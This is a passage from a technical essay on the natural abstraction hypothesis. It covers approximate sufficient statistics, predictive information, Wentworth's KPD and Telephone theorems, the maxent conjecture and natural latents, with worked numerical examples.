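Fisher information measures only how well data distinguish neighbouring parameter values, so a statistic can preserve all of it without being sufficient. Kagan and Shepp constructed an example, which *A note on insufficiency and the preservation of Fisher information* (2011) reinterprets geometrically. A small loss of Fisher information is therefore good evidence that a summary works well for estimating θ once its rough location is known, but weaker evidence that it works well for other questions.

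### Why half the bits are noise

If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the head count of a million coin flips contains 20 bits, but only 9.4 of them are information about the coin's bias. The other 10.6 come from chance variation in the particular run of flips.

In a million flips of a fair coin, the head count has a standard deviation of 500, so its last two digits are almost pure chance. Rounding the count to the nearest hundred leaves about 10,000 possible values, or 13.3 bits. If a forger generates a new sequence of flips from the rounded count, a judge who knows the coin's bias will correctly identify a sequence as real or forged at most about 51% of the time. For a trillion flips, the exact count takes 40 bits, and a count rounded to the same fraction of its standard deviation takes 23.3. Going from a million flips to a trillion therefore adds 20 bits to the exact summary but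 only 10 to the approximate one.

Hayashi and Tan (2016), in *Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, prove the general version. For data with a finite number of possible values and d free parameters, the exact counts need about d·log n bits. If a small error is acceptable, (d/2)·log n bits plus a constant are enough. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute the maximum likelihood estimate.
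2. Round it to the nearest point on a grid with spacing t/√n, and store that point.
3. To regenerate data, pick at random an estimate that would have been rounded to the stored point, then generate a data set that has this estimate.

The factor of one half comes from the number of grid points. The estimate is uncertain by an amount of order 1/√n, so a finer grid would mostly record noise. The grid has about √n/t points along each parameter, and the logarithm of √n is half the logarithm of n. Reducing t can make the error arbitrarily small while adding only a constant number of bits as n grows.

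The summary cannot be much smaller than this. With noticeably fewer grid points, the nearest one is usually so far from the true parameter that the two are easy to tell apart from n readings. Hayashi and Tan show that the error then approaches its maximum, even if whoever writes the summary knows the true parameter. The limit also matches the amount of information in the data, since n readings carry about (d/2)·log n bits about d parameters.

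Under regularity conditions like Le Cam's, the result holds for any model with a bounded range of parameters, not just exponential families, if we measure the error by variation distance. That distance determines how well a judge can detect forgeries. Relative entropy, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, is a stricter measure. By that measure, Hayashi and Tan can drive the error to zero for exponential families. For other models, they establish the same summary size only when the permitted error is at least d/2 in natural-logarithm units, or 0.72 bits per parameter.

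For the Cauchy model, storing an estimate of the centre takes far less space than storing the sample. At 32 bits per reading, a sorted sample of a million readings takes up to 13.5 million bits, even after subtracting the bits needed to record their order. If the centre lies in a range of 100 units, the best estimate has a standard error of 0.0014, and storing it to a precision of one-fifth of that error takes 19 bits.

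### Densities that no finite list of parameters describes

So far we have assumed a fixed number of unknowns. Now suppose a hospital records the time of day each patient arrives and assumes only that arrival times are independent draws from some density.

No exact summary is smaller than the sorted list of times. Two samples can share a value of a minimal sufficient statistic only if their likelihoods are proportional across all the candidate densities. If two samples differ, some time occurs more often in one than in the other, and a density with a small bump there favours the first sample. The bump can be smooth, so restricting the candidates to smooth densities does not help. (This kind of comparison needs care, because a density can be changed at isolated points without changing any probability. *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics* (2026) gives criteria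 designed to withstand such changes.)

Smoothness does help with approximation. The hospital can describe the density as a sum of sine and cosine waves with one cycle a day, two cycles a day, and so on. It estimates the coefficient of each wave by averaging that wave over the recorded times. If the density has smoothness s, meaning roughly that it has s derivatives of limited size, then keeping m coefficients causes two errors:

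- The omitted waves contribute a squared error of order m^(−2s).
- Chance variation in the estimated coefficients contributes about 1/n each, or m/n in total.

Adding coefficients reduces the first error and increases the second. The best balance is where the two are equal, at

m ≈ n^(1/(2s+1))

For s = 2 this is n^(1/5). Up to a constant factor that depends on how rough the density is, the hospital needs 10 coefficients for 100,000 arrivals, 16 for a million and 100 for ten billion. The number needed doubles when there is 32 times as much data. The squared error falls like n^(−4/5), which is slower than the 1/n of a model with finitely many parameters but is the best rate any method can guarantee under this assumption.

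Such a summary is good for drawing the density but much less useful for other purposes. Suppose the clerks often round arrival times to the nearest quarter hour. This produces a ripple in the density with 96 cycles a day, which a million exact records would easily reveal. Sixteen coefficients capture only frequencies up to about eight cycles a day, so an auditor with only those coefficients cannot detect the rounding.

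The coefficients also aren't unique, because another hospital might fit the same data with smooth polynomial pieces joined together. Each hospital could reproduce the other's curve to within about the error that both curves already have, but neither could recover the other's coefficients exactly. So two observers can agree approximately on the density while storing it in different variables.

### How much the past says about the future

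The number of coefficients depends on how one describes the density. Bialek and colleagues avoid this dependence by measuring predictive information, the mutual information between the observations so far and all future ones. They find that it can behave in three ways as the number of observations N grows.

They introduce these with a simulation of magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, in chains a billion spins long. In the first chain, each spin interacted only with its neighbours, with a fixed strength. In the second, they drew a new strength at random every 400,000 spins. In the third, they also let distant spins interact, with random strengths that tended to be weaker at greater distances. For each chain, they calculated the entropy of blocks of N consecutive spins and subtracted the part proportional to N. The remainder, which equals the predictive information, stayed constant in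 the first chain, grew logarithmically with N in the second and grew as a power of N in the third.

The explanation is how much there is to learn. When the interaction never changes, only the last spin matters for predicting the next, and a longer record adds nothing. More generally, if the next observation depends only on the current state, the predictive information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of states. When there are K unknown parameters, each further observation refines their values a little, and the predictive information grows as

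(K/2) · log₂ N

This has the same form as Hayashi and Tan's minimum summary size, with K in place of d. With one parameter and a million observations, the leading term is 10 bits.

Power-law growth occurs when more data keep revealing new features. Bialek and colleagues calculate the predictive information for an unknown density on an interval, using a prior that penalises steep slopes in the log-density. It grows like √N, because the data support about √N separate bins and each contributes a roughly constant number of bits. If the interval is as long as the prior's smoothness scale, their formula gives about 720 bits for a million observations. The growth rate agrees with the coefficient count, n^(1/(2s+1)). Under their prior the log-density is as jagged as a random walk, so s is about ½ and the count grows like √n.

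In all three cases, predictive information is a vanishing share of the total as the record gets longer, because the entropy of a random record grows in proportion to its length and predictive information must grow more slowly. If the statistics of the process don't change over time, most of what anyone observes over a long period is therefore useless for prediction. This is encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis because it holds without any assumption about exponential families. However, it limits only the amount of predictive information, and the memory needed to make the predictions can be larger, as the section on hidden-state processes explains.

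### Whether a growing summary is still compact

A reader of Wentworth's post on the KPD theorem asked whether sufficient statistics could be extended to include summaries that grow like log n, since these become vanishingly small relative to the data. Wentworth replied that the theorems already cover that case, because the exponential form must hold at any sample size where the summary has fewer dimensions than the data.

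For independent readings from one distribution, that form guarantees a summary of fixed size for every larger sample. An exact summary of such data therefore either can stop growing or must grow as fast as the sample. The hospital can use just n^(1/5) coefficients only because its summary is approximate.

An exact summary can grow slowly when the observations are of different kinds. Wentworth's example is someone who estimates a car's parameters by measuring its wheels, axles, gears and cylinders. Occasionally a measurement supplies a new kind of information, and the summary needs another dimension. This happens less often as the measurements accumulate. Wentworth saw nothing special about log n and expected much the same to hold for any growth slower than n.

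That seems the right attitude, particularly for size in bits. Even the head count of a coin needs more bits as the flips accumulate, so a ban on growth would exclude the simplest sufficient statistic there is. What matters is how fast the summary grows compared with the data, and for smooth densities the answer depends heavily on the number of dimensions. If each observation consists of D numbers, the same balance of errors gives

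m ≈ n^(D/(2s+D))

With s = 2 and a million observations, the number of coefficients is 16 for D = 1, about 19,000 for D = 10 and nearly 600,000 for D = 100. In the last case there is more than one coefficient for every two observations, but the squared error is still more than half what it would be with a single observation. Bialek and colleagues also expect faster growth in higher dimensions, but they did not calculate it.

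A photograph has millions of dimensions, so smoothness alone can't explain how photographs are summarised. A compact summary has to exploit more specific structure or answer a narrower question. Contrastive learning, a common way to train image models, answers a narrower question. The training program makes altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and adjusts a neural network until its outputs show which copies came from the same original. Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, prove that minimising the training loss of SimCLR, a well-known contrastive method, produces an approximately sufficient summary. They define approximate sufficiency with a broad class of measures of the difference between distributions, including relative entropy.

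How well the summary works on another task, such as classification, depends on how close it is to sufficiency and on the error that the alterations introduce. If the training program recolours images at random, colour is a poor guide to which copies belong together, and a network can discard it and still do nearly as well on its training task. Losing colour doesn't matter for telling a chair from a table, but it does for telling a ripe tomato from an unripe one. Two networks trained with different alterations can each come close to sufficiency for their own training task and still keep different information about the same photograph.

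## Networks with local interactions: two theorems by Wentworth

Most of the models so far treat observations as independent given the parameters, but physical observations usually aren't. A warm spot on a metal plate heats the metal around it, so the readings of two nearby thermometers are correlated even given the plate's average temperature. Wentworth's early argument that compact summaries are common in the physical world starts from how such influences spread. Direct interactions are local, so an event in one part of a system can affect a distant part only through everything in between. Each step adds noise, and chaos amplifies tiny disturbances until they obscure most of the earlier detail. Only a small amount of information, such as the total energy of a gas, should reach the distant part.

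Wentworth planned to check how small this remnant is by simulating physical systems in detail and measuring how much information about one region reaches another. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, his 2021 progress report, explains why this was hard. An exact calculation has to average over all the noise, which is infeasible for large systems, and even writing down the distribution takes too much space. For a chair made of 100 patches of wood with ten possible states each, a full table of probabilities has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Linear approximations also failed, because one can't tell from a small region which information chaos will erase. Wentworth therefore turned to two tools that physicists use for chaotic systems, exponential families and conserved quantities, and proved a theorem about each.

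### Bayes nets and Markov blankets

A Bayes net is a diagram in which arrows run into each variable from the variables that directly influence it, its parents. The arrows never form a loop. The joint probability is a product with one factor per variable:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁, θ) · … · p(xₙ | parents of xₙ, θ)

Independent readings have no arrows between them. If each hour's temperature depends only on the previous hour's, the diagram is a single row.

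The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children (the variables it directly influences) and its children's other parents. Once the values in the blanket are known, the rest of the network gives no further information about the variable. The children's other parents are included because they are alternative explanations for the children's values. If a fuse has blown and either the kettle or the heater could have caused it, learning that the heater was off makes the kettle a more likely cause.

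In a single row, the blanket of a variable is its two neighbours. In a circuit where each gate has two inputs and feeds two other gates, a gate's blanket has six members: its two parents, its two children and each child's other parent. A region can also have a blanket. For example, a closed layer of air around a toaster separates it from the rest of the room, if we ignore radiation and the power cord.

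### The generalised KPD theorem

The simplest version in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* concerns readings that are independent given θ but may all have different distributions. Scientists who estimate the same physical constants from many unlike experiments are in this position. Suppose that a smooth summary of D numbers is sufficient for θ. Then all but at most D of the readings must fit the exponential form:

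p(x | θ) = (1/Z(θ)) · exp( U(θ)·Σgᵢ(xᵢ) ) · ∏p(xᵢ | θ₀) · ∏p(xᵢ | θ)

The sum and the first product run over the ordinary readings, and the last product runs over the exceptions. U and each gᵢ are lists of at most D numbers, θ₀ is a fixed reference value, and Z makes the total probability one.

The theorem has to allow exceptions because a summary of D numbers can store D readings. Suppose one reading comes from a Cauchy distribution with centre θ and 999 others do not depend on θ. The Cauchy reading alone is then an exact one-number summary of the data set, even though the Cauchy family is not exponential. If the readings all have the same distribution, we can swap any exception with an ordinary reading, so there are no exceptions when there are more than D readings, and the theorem reduces to the original one.

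For a sparse Bayes net, the formula is the same except that each gᵢ can also depend on the parents of xᵢ. The exceptions are now grouped into neighbourhoods, and there are fewer than k²D exceptions in total if no Markov blanket has more than k members.

A greenhouse gives a simple example. Each hour, the temperature's deviation from its long-run average is θ times the previous hour's deviation, plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. Compared with θ = 0, the log-likelihood is

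θ·Σxₜxₜ₊₁ − (θ²/2)·Σxₜ²

so two sums are sufficient for any number of hours. Each term of these sums involves only one hour or two consecutive hours, and there are no exceptions.

### The Additive Summary Equation

Like the original proof, this one starts from log-likelihood ratios, which a sufficient summary G must determine for every θ. By Bayes' rule, they are the amounts by which the data shift the log-odds of θ against θ₀. Here they add over the factors of the network:

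Σφᵢ(xᵢ, parents of xᵢ; θ) = F(G(x); θ)

where φᵢ is the log-ratio of the i-th factor at θ to the same factor at θ₀. Wentworth calls this the Additive Summary Equation. The terms can all be different functions and can share variables, unlike in the original proof. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Differentiate both sides with respect to every variable. This gives a matrix with a column for each variable and a row for each θ. Column j lists how a small change in xⱼ would shift the log-odds of every θ. Because all the data act through the D numbers in G, the matrix has rank at most D.
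2. Go to a point where the rank is as high as it ever gets. Choose at most D columns from which all the other columns can be built as linear combinations, and call the corresponding variables B.
3. The variable xⱼ appears only in its own factor and in those of its children, so column j depends only on xⱼ and its Markov blanket. Freeze the variables in B and their blankets. The chosen columns then stay constant whatever the other variables do.
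4. Vary the other variables. Every column must remain a combination of the chosen ones, or the rank would exceed its maximum. So these variables can shift the log-odds only along at most D fixed directions.
5. Integrate. Together, the factors that involve no frozen variable contribute U(θ)·Σgᵢ plus a term that depends on θ alone. Exponentiating gives the exponential form. The factors that do involve a frozen variable are the exceptions.

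If a network of a million variables has the circuit wiring described above, with k = 6, and an exact summary of D = 10 numbers, then it has fewer than 36 × 10 = 360 exceptions. Over 99.96% of its variables therefore fit the exponential form. Counting the affected gates directly gives a smaller upper bound of 150 exceptions, because each variable in B affects at most 15 factors.

The k²D limit becomes useless for large summaries. Above D ≈ 27,800 it exceeds a million, so every variable could be an exception. It is also useless when one variable interacts directly with most of the others, as a thermostat might in a building with a thousand rooms, because that variable's neighbourhood can cover the network.

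### What follows if a small summary exists

Nothing in this proof produces a summary. It starts from a summary of D numbers and works out what the distribution must look like.

Without this assumption, locality doesn't guarantee a small exact summary, even if there is only one parameter to learn about. Suppose the noise in the greenhouse is Cauchy instead of normal. The diagram is still a single row, each temperature interacts directly with only two others, and there is one unknown parameter. But a Cauchy factor can't be written in the exponential form with any finite number of terms, so every factor has to be an exception. A blanket in a single row has two members, so there can be at most 4D exceptions. Any smooth exact summary therefore needs at least one number for every four hours of data.

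Wentworth acknowledged this gap in an exchange about the theorem. He agreed that he had conflated a small set of parameters that makes distant observations independent with a small summary of the information the observations contain about those parameters. The theorem needs the summary, and a small set of parameters doesn't provide one.

Wentworth concludes that exponential families should appear in most places where low-dimensional summaries exist. The theorem supports this for exact summaries of sparse networks, but it is not evidence that such summaries are common. It arguably suggests that they are rare, as they are for independent readings, because a tiny change to a model usually destroys its exponential form.

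### Do small violations do only small damage?

Real summaries are approximate, so it matters whether the theorem still holds with small errors. Wentworth believes it does. He argues that because the proof uses smooth methods, a network with an approximate small summary should approximately fit the exponential form.

This is still a conjecture. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives a detailed proof of the exact theorem, though some regularity conditions still need to be clarified, and extends the theorem to networks whose links have no direction. It does not prove an approximate version.

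Smoothness alone won't give an approximate theorem, because the proof works with derivatives. An error of 0.001·sin(1,000,000x) in a log-likelihood never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1,000. An approximate theorem would have to rule out such small, rapid oscillations or use a measure of error that they don't affect. Errors can also accumulate. If each of a million factors is off by 0.001, the total could be off by 1,000, and a difference of only 5 in log-likelihood is strong evidence for one parameter value over another.

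The Cauchy samples in the previous section suggest that the claim is partly right. No exponential family with three terms comes close to the Cauchy densities over a wide range of centres, yet three numbers were nearly enough to summarise a large sample, because its likelihood is almost normal near the true centre. A correct approximate theorem might therefore apply only to the parameter values that remain plausible given the data. Such a theorem would be enough for many purposes, but it would not determine the form of the individual factors, which is what Wentworth wanted for representing large systems efficiently.

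### The Telephone theorem

Wentworth's other theorem is directly about information that travels a long way. *Information At A Distance Is Mediated By Deterministic Constraints* (2021) compares physical systems to the children's game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. The words usually change beyond recognition, but the message often keeps roughly its original length. In a physical system, the messages are successive Markov blankets, such as layers of air at growing distances from a toaster, or successive states of one system, such as a box of gas.

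Such a sequence is a Markov chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, in which each message depends on the earlier ones only through the message just before it. Let fₙ(Mₙ) be the probabilities that someone who sees only Mₙ should assign to the possible values of M₀. This is a sufficient summary of Mₙ for the purpose of inferring M₀. The theorem is that fₙ(Mₙ) settles down as n grows, so that

fₙ(Mₙ) ≈ fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

with an error that tends to zero. In the limit, the chain passes on unchanged whatever it still carries about M₀. Wentworth calls an equality of this kind between neighbouring messages a deterministic constraint.

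Chan, Lang and Jenner give a short proof. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) can never rise along the chain, and it can't fall below zero, so it approaches some limit. Far enough along, the drop between step n and any later step m is smaller than any chosen ε. For a Markov chain, this drop equals

I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₘ) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₘ)

which is what Mₙ could still add for someone who already knows Mₘ. If it is nearly zero, M₀ and Mₙ are nearly independent given Mₘ, and predictions of M₀ from Mₙ and from Mₘ must nearly agree.

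Take a chain that carries a single fair bit and flips it with probability 0.01 at every step. After n steps, the bit is wrong with probability

(1 − 0.98ⁿ)/2

The message carries 0.92 bits of information about the original after one step and 0.56 after ten. After 100 steps, the bit is wrong 43.4% of the time, and only 0.013 bits of information remain. As the chain gets longer, the probability that the original was a 1 approaches 50%, whichever value arrives. This limiting probability is the quantity the chain passes on unchanged, and it carries no information about the original.

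In a chain where M₀ is a million random bits and each later message is a perfect copy of it, every message carries a million bits about M₀, however long the chain is. The theorem holds for this chain as well as the noisy one, but here the quantity that passes unchanged is the entire message, so the smallest exact summary for predicting M₀ is as large as M₀ itself.

### Information that survives without exact copying

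The theorem does not require a constraint to hold exactly at any particular step. Wentworth illustrates this with pieces of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match an old one, with an independent error of standard deviation σ in each, and throws the old piece away. They then cut two pieces to match each of those, and so on. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ pieces, and their average length differs from the original by an error with variance

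σ²·(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)

which never exceeds σ². If original lengths vary with a standard deviation of 10σ, the first pair of strings carries 3.8 bits about the original. That falls to 3.3 bits and stays there. If a worker cuts only one new piece each time, the errors add up, and after 100 rounds just half a bit remains.

In the branching case, the quantity that persists is the average length. It changes slightly in every round, but by the twentieth round the typical change is only about σ/1,000, and it keeps shrinking. Wentworth suspects that all constraints that hold only in the limit work this way, by averaging out independent noise, but he has no proof.

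A chain of fixed size cannot avoid this loss in the same way. If a message has finitely many possible values, and at every step there is some fixed chance of noise turning any value into any other, all the information eventually disappears, but this can take a very long time. For example, suppose a device stores eleven copies of a bit. At each step it resets all the copies to the majority value, and noise then flips each copy with probability 0.01. Noise overturns the majority only about four times in ten billion steps, so after a million steps the copies still carry more than 0.99 bits of information about the original. After ten billion steps they carry less than a ten-millionth of a bit.

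For any practical purpose, this device transmits one bit, and the majority value is a perfect summary of the eleven copies. But the device transmits nothing in the infinite limit, so we would miss this summary if we counted only what survives in the limit as useful.

### What the theorem leaves open

Chan, Lang and Jenner make both of these points about the Telephone theorem in general. The theorem doesn't bound how much information survives, and the summaries that people care about apply at finite distances. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away, but in another galaxy noise has erased every trace of it, and nothing about the gear will matter at the heat death of the universe. They would rather know whether there are distinct scales, each with its own summaries, or whether detail fades smoothly with distance. One way to look for scales is to plot the surviving information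 against distance and search for plateaus. The eleven-copy device has a plateau more than a million steps long, while the single noisy bit has none.

Chan, Lang and Jenner's criticism of the size claim was aimed at Wentworth's statement that he considered abstractability, the first of his three claims, "basically proven". Wentworth added that he had not yet addressed the dimension of the summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner agree that the universe has good small summaries at large distances, but they base this on examples and intuition. They argue that the small size is the content of the claim and that the theorems don't address it.

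In his reply, Wentworth conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited at the time" and had made too strong a claim. For a while, intuitions from physics had led him to think that deterministic constraints imply low dimension in practice, but he now thought this was arguably not true in general. He also agreed about finite distances, and later added that the finite case had turned out to be harder than he expected.

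The intuition from physics comes from cases like the gas. Collisions scramble the positions and velocities of the molecules, and in a sealed box only a few numbers, such as the energy, the volume and the number of molecules, help with long-term predictions. But many physical systems preserve far more information. A hard disk holds trillions of bits for years. A reader of the Telephone post objected that every pixel of what a person sees is information from a distance, and that this is far more than anyone's model of the world contains. Another reader pointed to starlight, which crosses light years of nearly empty space. A reply there notes that the light still passes through many layers, each of which preserves the information almost perfectly. A telescope can therefore receive a detailed image of a distant galaxy, so the summary of what the galaxy sends out must be large too.

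Locality therefore explains why influences must pass through many layers, but how much gets through depends on the noise in those layers. Very little gets through a hot gas, while almost everything can get through a vacuum or a well-protected memory. Showing that most systems are more like the gas would require measurements or an additional argument about noise.

In the discussion under his post, Wentworth hoped for such an argument. He thought that a large flow of information in one direction through a network might limit the flow in other directions, so that most pairs of distant regions could share only a little information. That limit would let him apply the generalised KPD theorem, which he agreed does not itself rule out high-dimensional correlations. The idea seems promising because a boundary's capacity limits what can cross it. But a boundary with a million noisy channels can still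 carry a lot, so the limit might be far too loose to make a summary compact.

Even a bound on size would leave other parts of the natural abstraction hypothesis unsupported. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that no theorem in this line shows that different minds settle on the same summaries. They add that mutual information does not measure how much computation it takes to use the information. An encrypted message can contain all the information in the original and be useless to anyone without the key, so two minds could hold the same information in forms that neither could translate. Wentworth agreed with this as well, and said it had become his main area of work.

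### The maximum-entropy conjecture

Wentworth hoped to join the two theorems. In a gas, the conserved quantities are also the statistics in the exponential family that describes the molecules, so the quantities that survive at a distance might play this role everywhere. *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022) states the conjecture for a network of low-level variables x and a set of high-level variables y, such as the positions of atoms and a temperature:

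p(x | y) = (1/Z) · p(x) · exp( λ(y)·Σfᵢ(xᵢ, parents of xᵢ) )

This is the maximum-entropy distribution (relative to p(x)) for given averages of the features Σfᵢ. Someone who knows y should be as uncertain as possible about the atoms, apart from those averages. For a gas at a fixed temperature, the feature is the energy, and λ is proportional to minus one over the temperature.

The form would save a great deal of space. If each term fᵢ for the chair involves three patches of wood, it needs a table of 1,000 entries. A hundred such tables describe a feature of the whole chair with 100,000 numbers, whereas the full distribution has 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

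Wentworth offered two partial arguments. One starts from the Telephone theorem. Someone who sees Mₙ₊₁ doesn't know exactly what Mₙ was, so their probabilities for M₀ are an average of the probabilities they might have had on seeing Mₙ. Averaging tends to raise entropy, but it leaves some expected values unchanged. Wentworth expected the entropy to keep rising until it was as high as those fixed expected values allowed. He called the argument hand-wavy, though he had checked the result by computer in small systems.

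The argument has a gap, because a quantity can keep rising without reaching its maximum. The conjecture is also informative only if the number of features is small, which again has to be shown separately. With one feature for every possible state, any distribution that gives each state a positive probability fits the formula. In the perfect copying chain, for example, every detail of the message would count as a conserved feature.

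The other argument uses redundancy, meaning information that several parts of a system carry at once. We start with a complete state of the network, X⁰. We then pick one variable at random, replace its value with a new draw from its distribution given all the others, and repeat this many times to get X. This soon erases any detail that only one variable carried. The rotation speed of a gear survives because every patch of the gear carries it, so when one patch is redrawn, the others restore it. If the distribution of X given X⁰ factorises along the original sparse network and only a few quantities survive, the generalised KPD theorem gives the exponential form, with some exceptions.

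In late 2022, Wentworth announced in that year's update of *The Plan* that he had "a satisfying proof of the maxent form" for Bayes nets and intended to publish it. The proof turned out to be wrong in the factorisation step. By March 2023, he thought the statement itself was 80% likely to be false, as Chan, Lang and Jenner report from a private conversation.

A three-bit circuit shows how this step can fail. Let A and B be independent fair coin flips, and let C be 1 only if both are 1. Start from a state with C = 0. Redrawing C never changes it, because A and B determine it. Redrawing A or B never makes both 1, because C is 0. After many rounds, the pair (A, B) is equally likely to be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0). If A is now 1, B must be 0, so the two are no longer independent. The original network has no arrow between A and B, so the new distribution does not factorise along it. This disproves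 the step as a general rule but leaves open whether some version of the conjecture holds for large systems with a few exceptions.

There was little experimental evidence. In the same update, Wentworth mentions that he and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple local rule, and that this "basically did not work". A calculation of local abstractions in an image-generating neural network went quite well. He had not written up either experiment, so it is hard to know whether the Game of Life or the method caused the failure.

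### The Lightcone theorem

Wentworth's later *The Lightcone Theorem* again redraws variables, but avoids the infinite limit by stopping after a finite number of rounds, T. In each round, a variable's new value depends only on its neighbours, so an influence can spread by at most one link. Two variables more than 2T links apart can't have received any influence from the same place, so they are independent given the starting state X⁰. In a row of 1,000 variables, for example, ten rounds leave any two variables more than 20 places apart independent given X⁰.

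This is exact and holds at finite distances. But X⁰ is a complete state of the system, as large as what it is supposed to summarise. To get a compact summary, Wentworth extracts the part of X⁰ that is relevant to X, which he describes as "hopefully much smaller" than X. In their work on natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell treat finite systems more fully. They attach an explicit error to each condition and ask when two observers' summaries must agree, rather than assuming that a small summary exists.

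## Two correlated variables: when an exact shared latent exists

A summary can be sufficient for one observer and useless to another, so the natural abstraction hypothesis needs some condition that makes different observers arrive at the same summary. Wentworth and Lorell look for such a condition on latent variables by asking when an agent can be certain that any other agent's latents determine its own.

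*A visual guide to natural latents* uses the example of a field of tulips and sunflowers. Sunflowers are tall and yellow, while tulips are short and red, so a plant's colour is evidence about its height. Here are some made-up probabilities for a plant picked at random:

| | 30 cm | 50 cm | 150 cm | 200 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| pink | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| yellow | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
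| orange | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The species, which is not in the table, explains the whole correlation between colour and height. Among tulips, 60% are 30 cm tall whether they are red or pink, and among sunflowers, half are 150 cm tall whether they are yellow or orange. Anyone who sees either the colour or the height can name the species.

### Mediation and redundancy

Write X₁ for the colour and X₂ for the height. A latent Λ mediates between them if they are independent given Λ:

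P(x₁, x₂ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) · P(x₂ | Λ)

A latent is redundant if each observable determines it separately, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell define them for any number of observables. The next section covers the approximate versions.

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A constant is always redundant. The colour itself always mediates, because someone who knows the colour learns nothing more about it from the height. To satisfy both, a latent must contain enough information to mediate but not so much that it stops being redundant. The colour of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of a photograph if every patch shows it, but it is not a mediator if the patches also share lighting that varies between photographs.

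### A mediator determines every redundant latent

The main theorem connects the two conditions. If Λ is a mediator and R is redundant, then Λ determines R. For observables with a finite number of values, the proof takes four steps:

1. Fix a value λ of the mediator. Given λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. Let p be the probability, given λ, that R takes some particular value r. By independence, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal r with probability p².
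3. The two functions always agree, so they both equal r with probability p.
4. Therefore p² = p, which means that p is 0 or 1. Given λ, R has only one possible value.

Wentworth and Lorell picture the mediator as the only route for information between the observables, so anything that can be fully determined from either observable alone must have passed through it.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Every mediator determines it because it is redundant, so it is the smallest mediator. It also determines every redundant latent because it is a mediator, so it is the largest redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same observables must therefore determine each other, and can differ only in their labels. In the flower field, "tulip or sunflower" and "under or over a metre tall" are the same latent. The example of two observers with room to store only one bit about two coin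 flips lacked this uniqueness.

### Translating between two models

Suppose Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the field. Wentworth and Lorell assume that:

- both models assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else;
- both agents divide what they observe into the same X₁ and X₂;
- each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂.

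Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers if and only if hers is natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, the guarantee follows from the theorem, because Bob's latent is a mediator. Conversely, if the guarantee holds, Alice's latent must be a function of any mediator Bob chooses. X₁ and X₂ are both mediators, so her latent must be a function of each of them alone, which is the redundancy condition.

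If Alice uses the exact colour as her latent and Bob uses the exact height, both latents explain the correlation perfectly, but Bob cannot tell from the height whether a tulip is red or pink. If Alice uses the species instead, Bob can always work out the species from his latent, though there is no guaranteed limit on the computation this takes. Alice cannot always work out Bob's latent from hers, because his may contain details that hers lacks.

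The assumptions are strong. Agents with different evidence rarely make exactly the same predictions, and a later section shows that dividing the same system into different variables can create or destroy a natural latent. The converse rules out only a guarantee of agreement that holds for every possible Bob. Without a natural latent, two minds' predictions and explanations don't guarantee that they agree, but they still might. Two people with similar brains, for example, may well share a concept that is not natural in this sense.

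### Finding the blocks

An exact natural latent exists exactly when X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that each of them determines. There is a simple way to look for that quantity in a table with a finite number of rows and columns:

1. Pick a row, and mark every column where it has a nonzero entry.
2. Mark every row that has a nonzero entry in a marked column.
3. Repeat until there is nothing new to mark. The marked rows and columns form a block.
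4. Start again with an unmarked row, until every row belongs to a block.

If colour x₁ can occur together with height x₂, then f₁(x₁) must equal f₂(x₂). A redundant latent therefore has the same value throughout a block, because the block's nonzero cells are connected through shared rows and columns. In the field, the red and pink rows and the 30 cm and 50 cm columns form one block. The most detailed redundant latent is the label of the block. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) describes this decomposition and notes that the label is unique for every pair of variables, apart from renaming.

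Only the block label can be a natural latent, up to renaming and values that never occur, so we only need to check whether it mediates. The label mediates if the rows within each block are proportional. The red and pink rows are proportional, since 0.24/0.16 = 0.06/0.04.

Suppose instead that taller tulips were more often red. Colour and height would each still reveal the species, but they would remain correlated among tulips, so no exact natural latent would exist. The zeros also have to divide the table into separate blocks. *A visual guide to natural latents* includes a ten-by-ten table in which the two values never differ by more than two, like readings from two thermometers that always agree to within two degrees. More than half of the entries are zero, but the possible ranges overlap, so the nonzero entries connect the lowest reading to the highest and the whole table forms one block.

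Listing the colours and heights in a random order scatters the nonzero entries across the table, which can make the blocks hard to see, but the procedure still finds the same blocks.

A natural latent is harder to find with more than two observables. Suppose two newspapers print the full text of an agency report and a third prints only its headline. All three contain the headline, but the headline doesn't explain why the first two have the same body text. The body text can't be part of a redundant latent, because the third newspaper doesn't contain it.

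Exact natural latents are also closely connected to sufficient statistics. To predict the height, we can merge any colours that give the same prediction, such as red and pink. The result is the minimal sufficient summary of colour for predicting height. Merging heights in the same way gives the minimal summary of height for predicting colour. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (Wang, Ishwar and Rane, 2014) in effect proves that an exact natural latent exists if and only if these two summaries determine each other. Both summaries always exist, but usually they don't determine each other.

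### When every combination is possible

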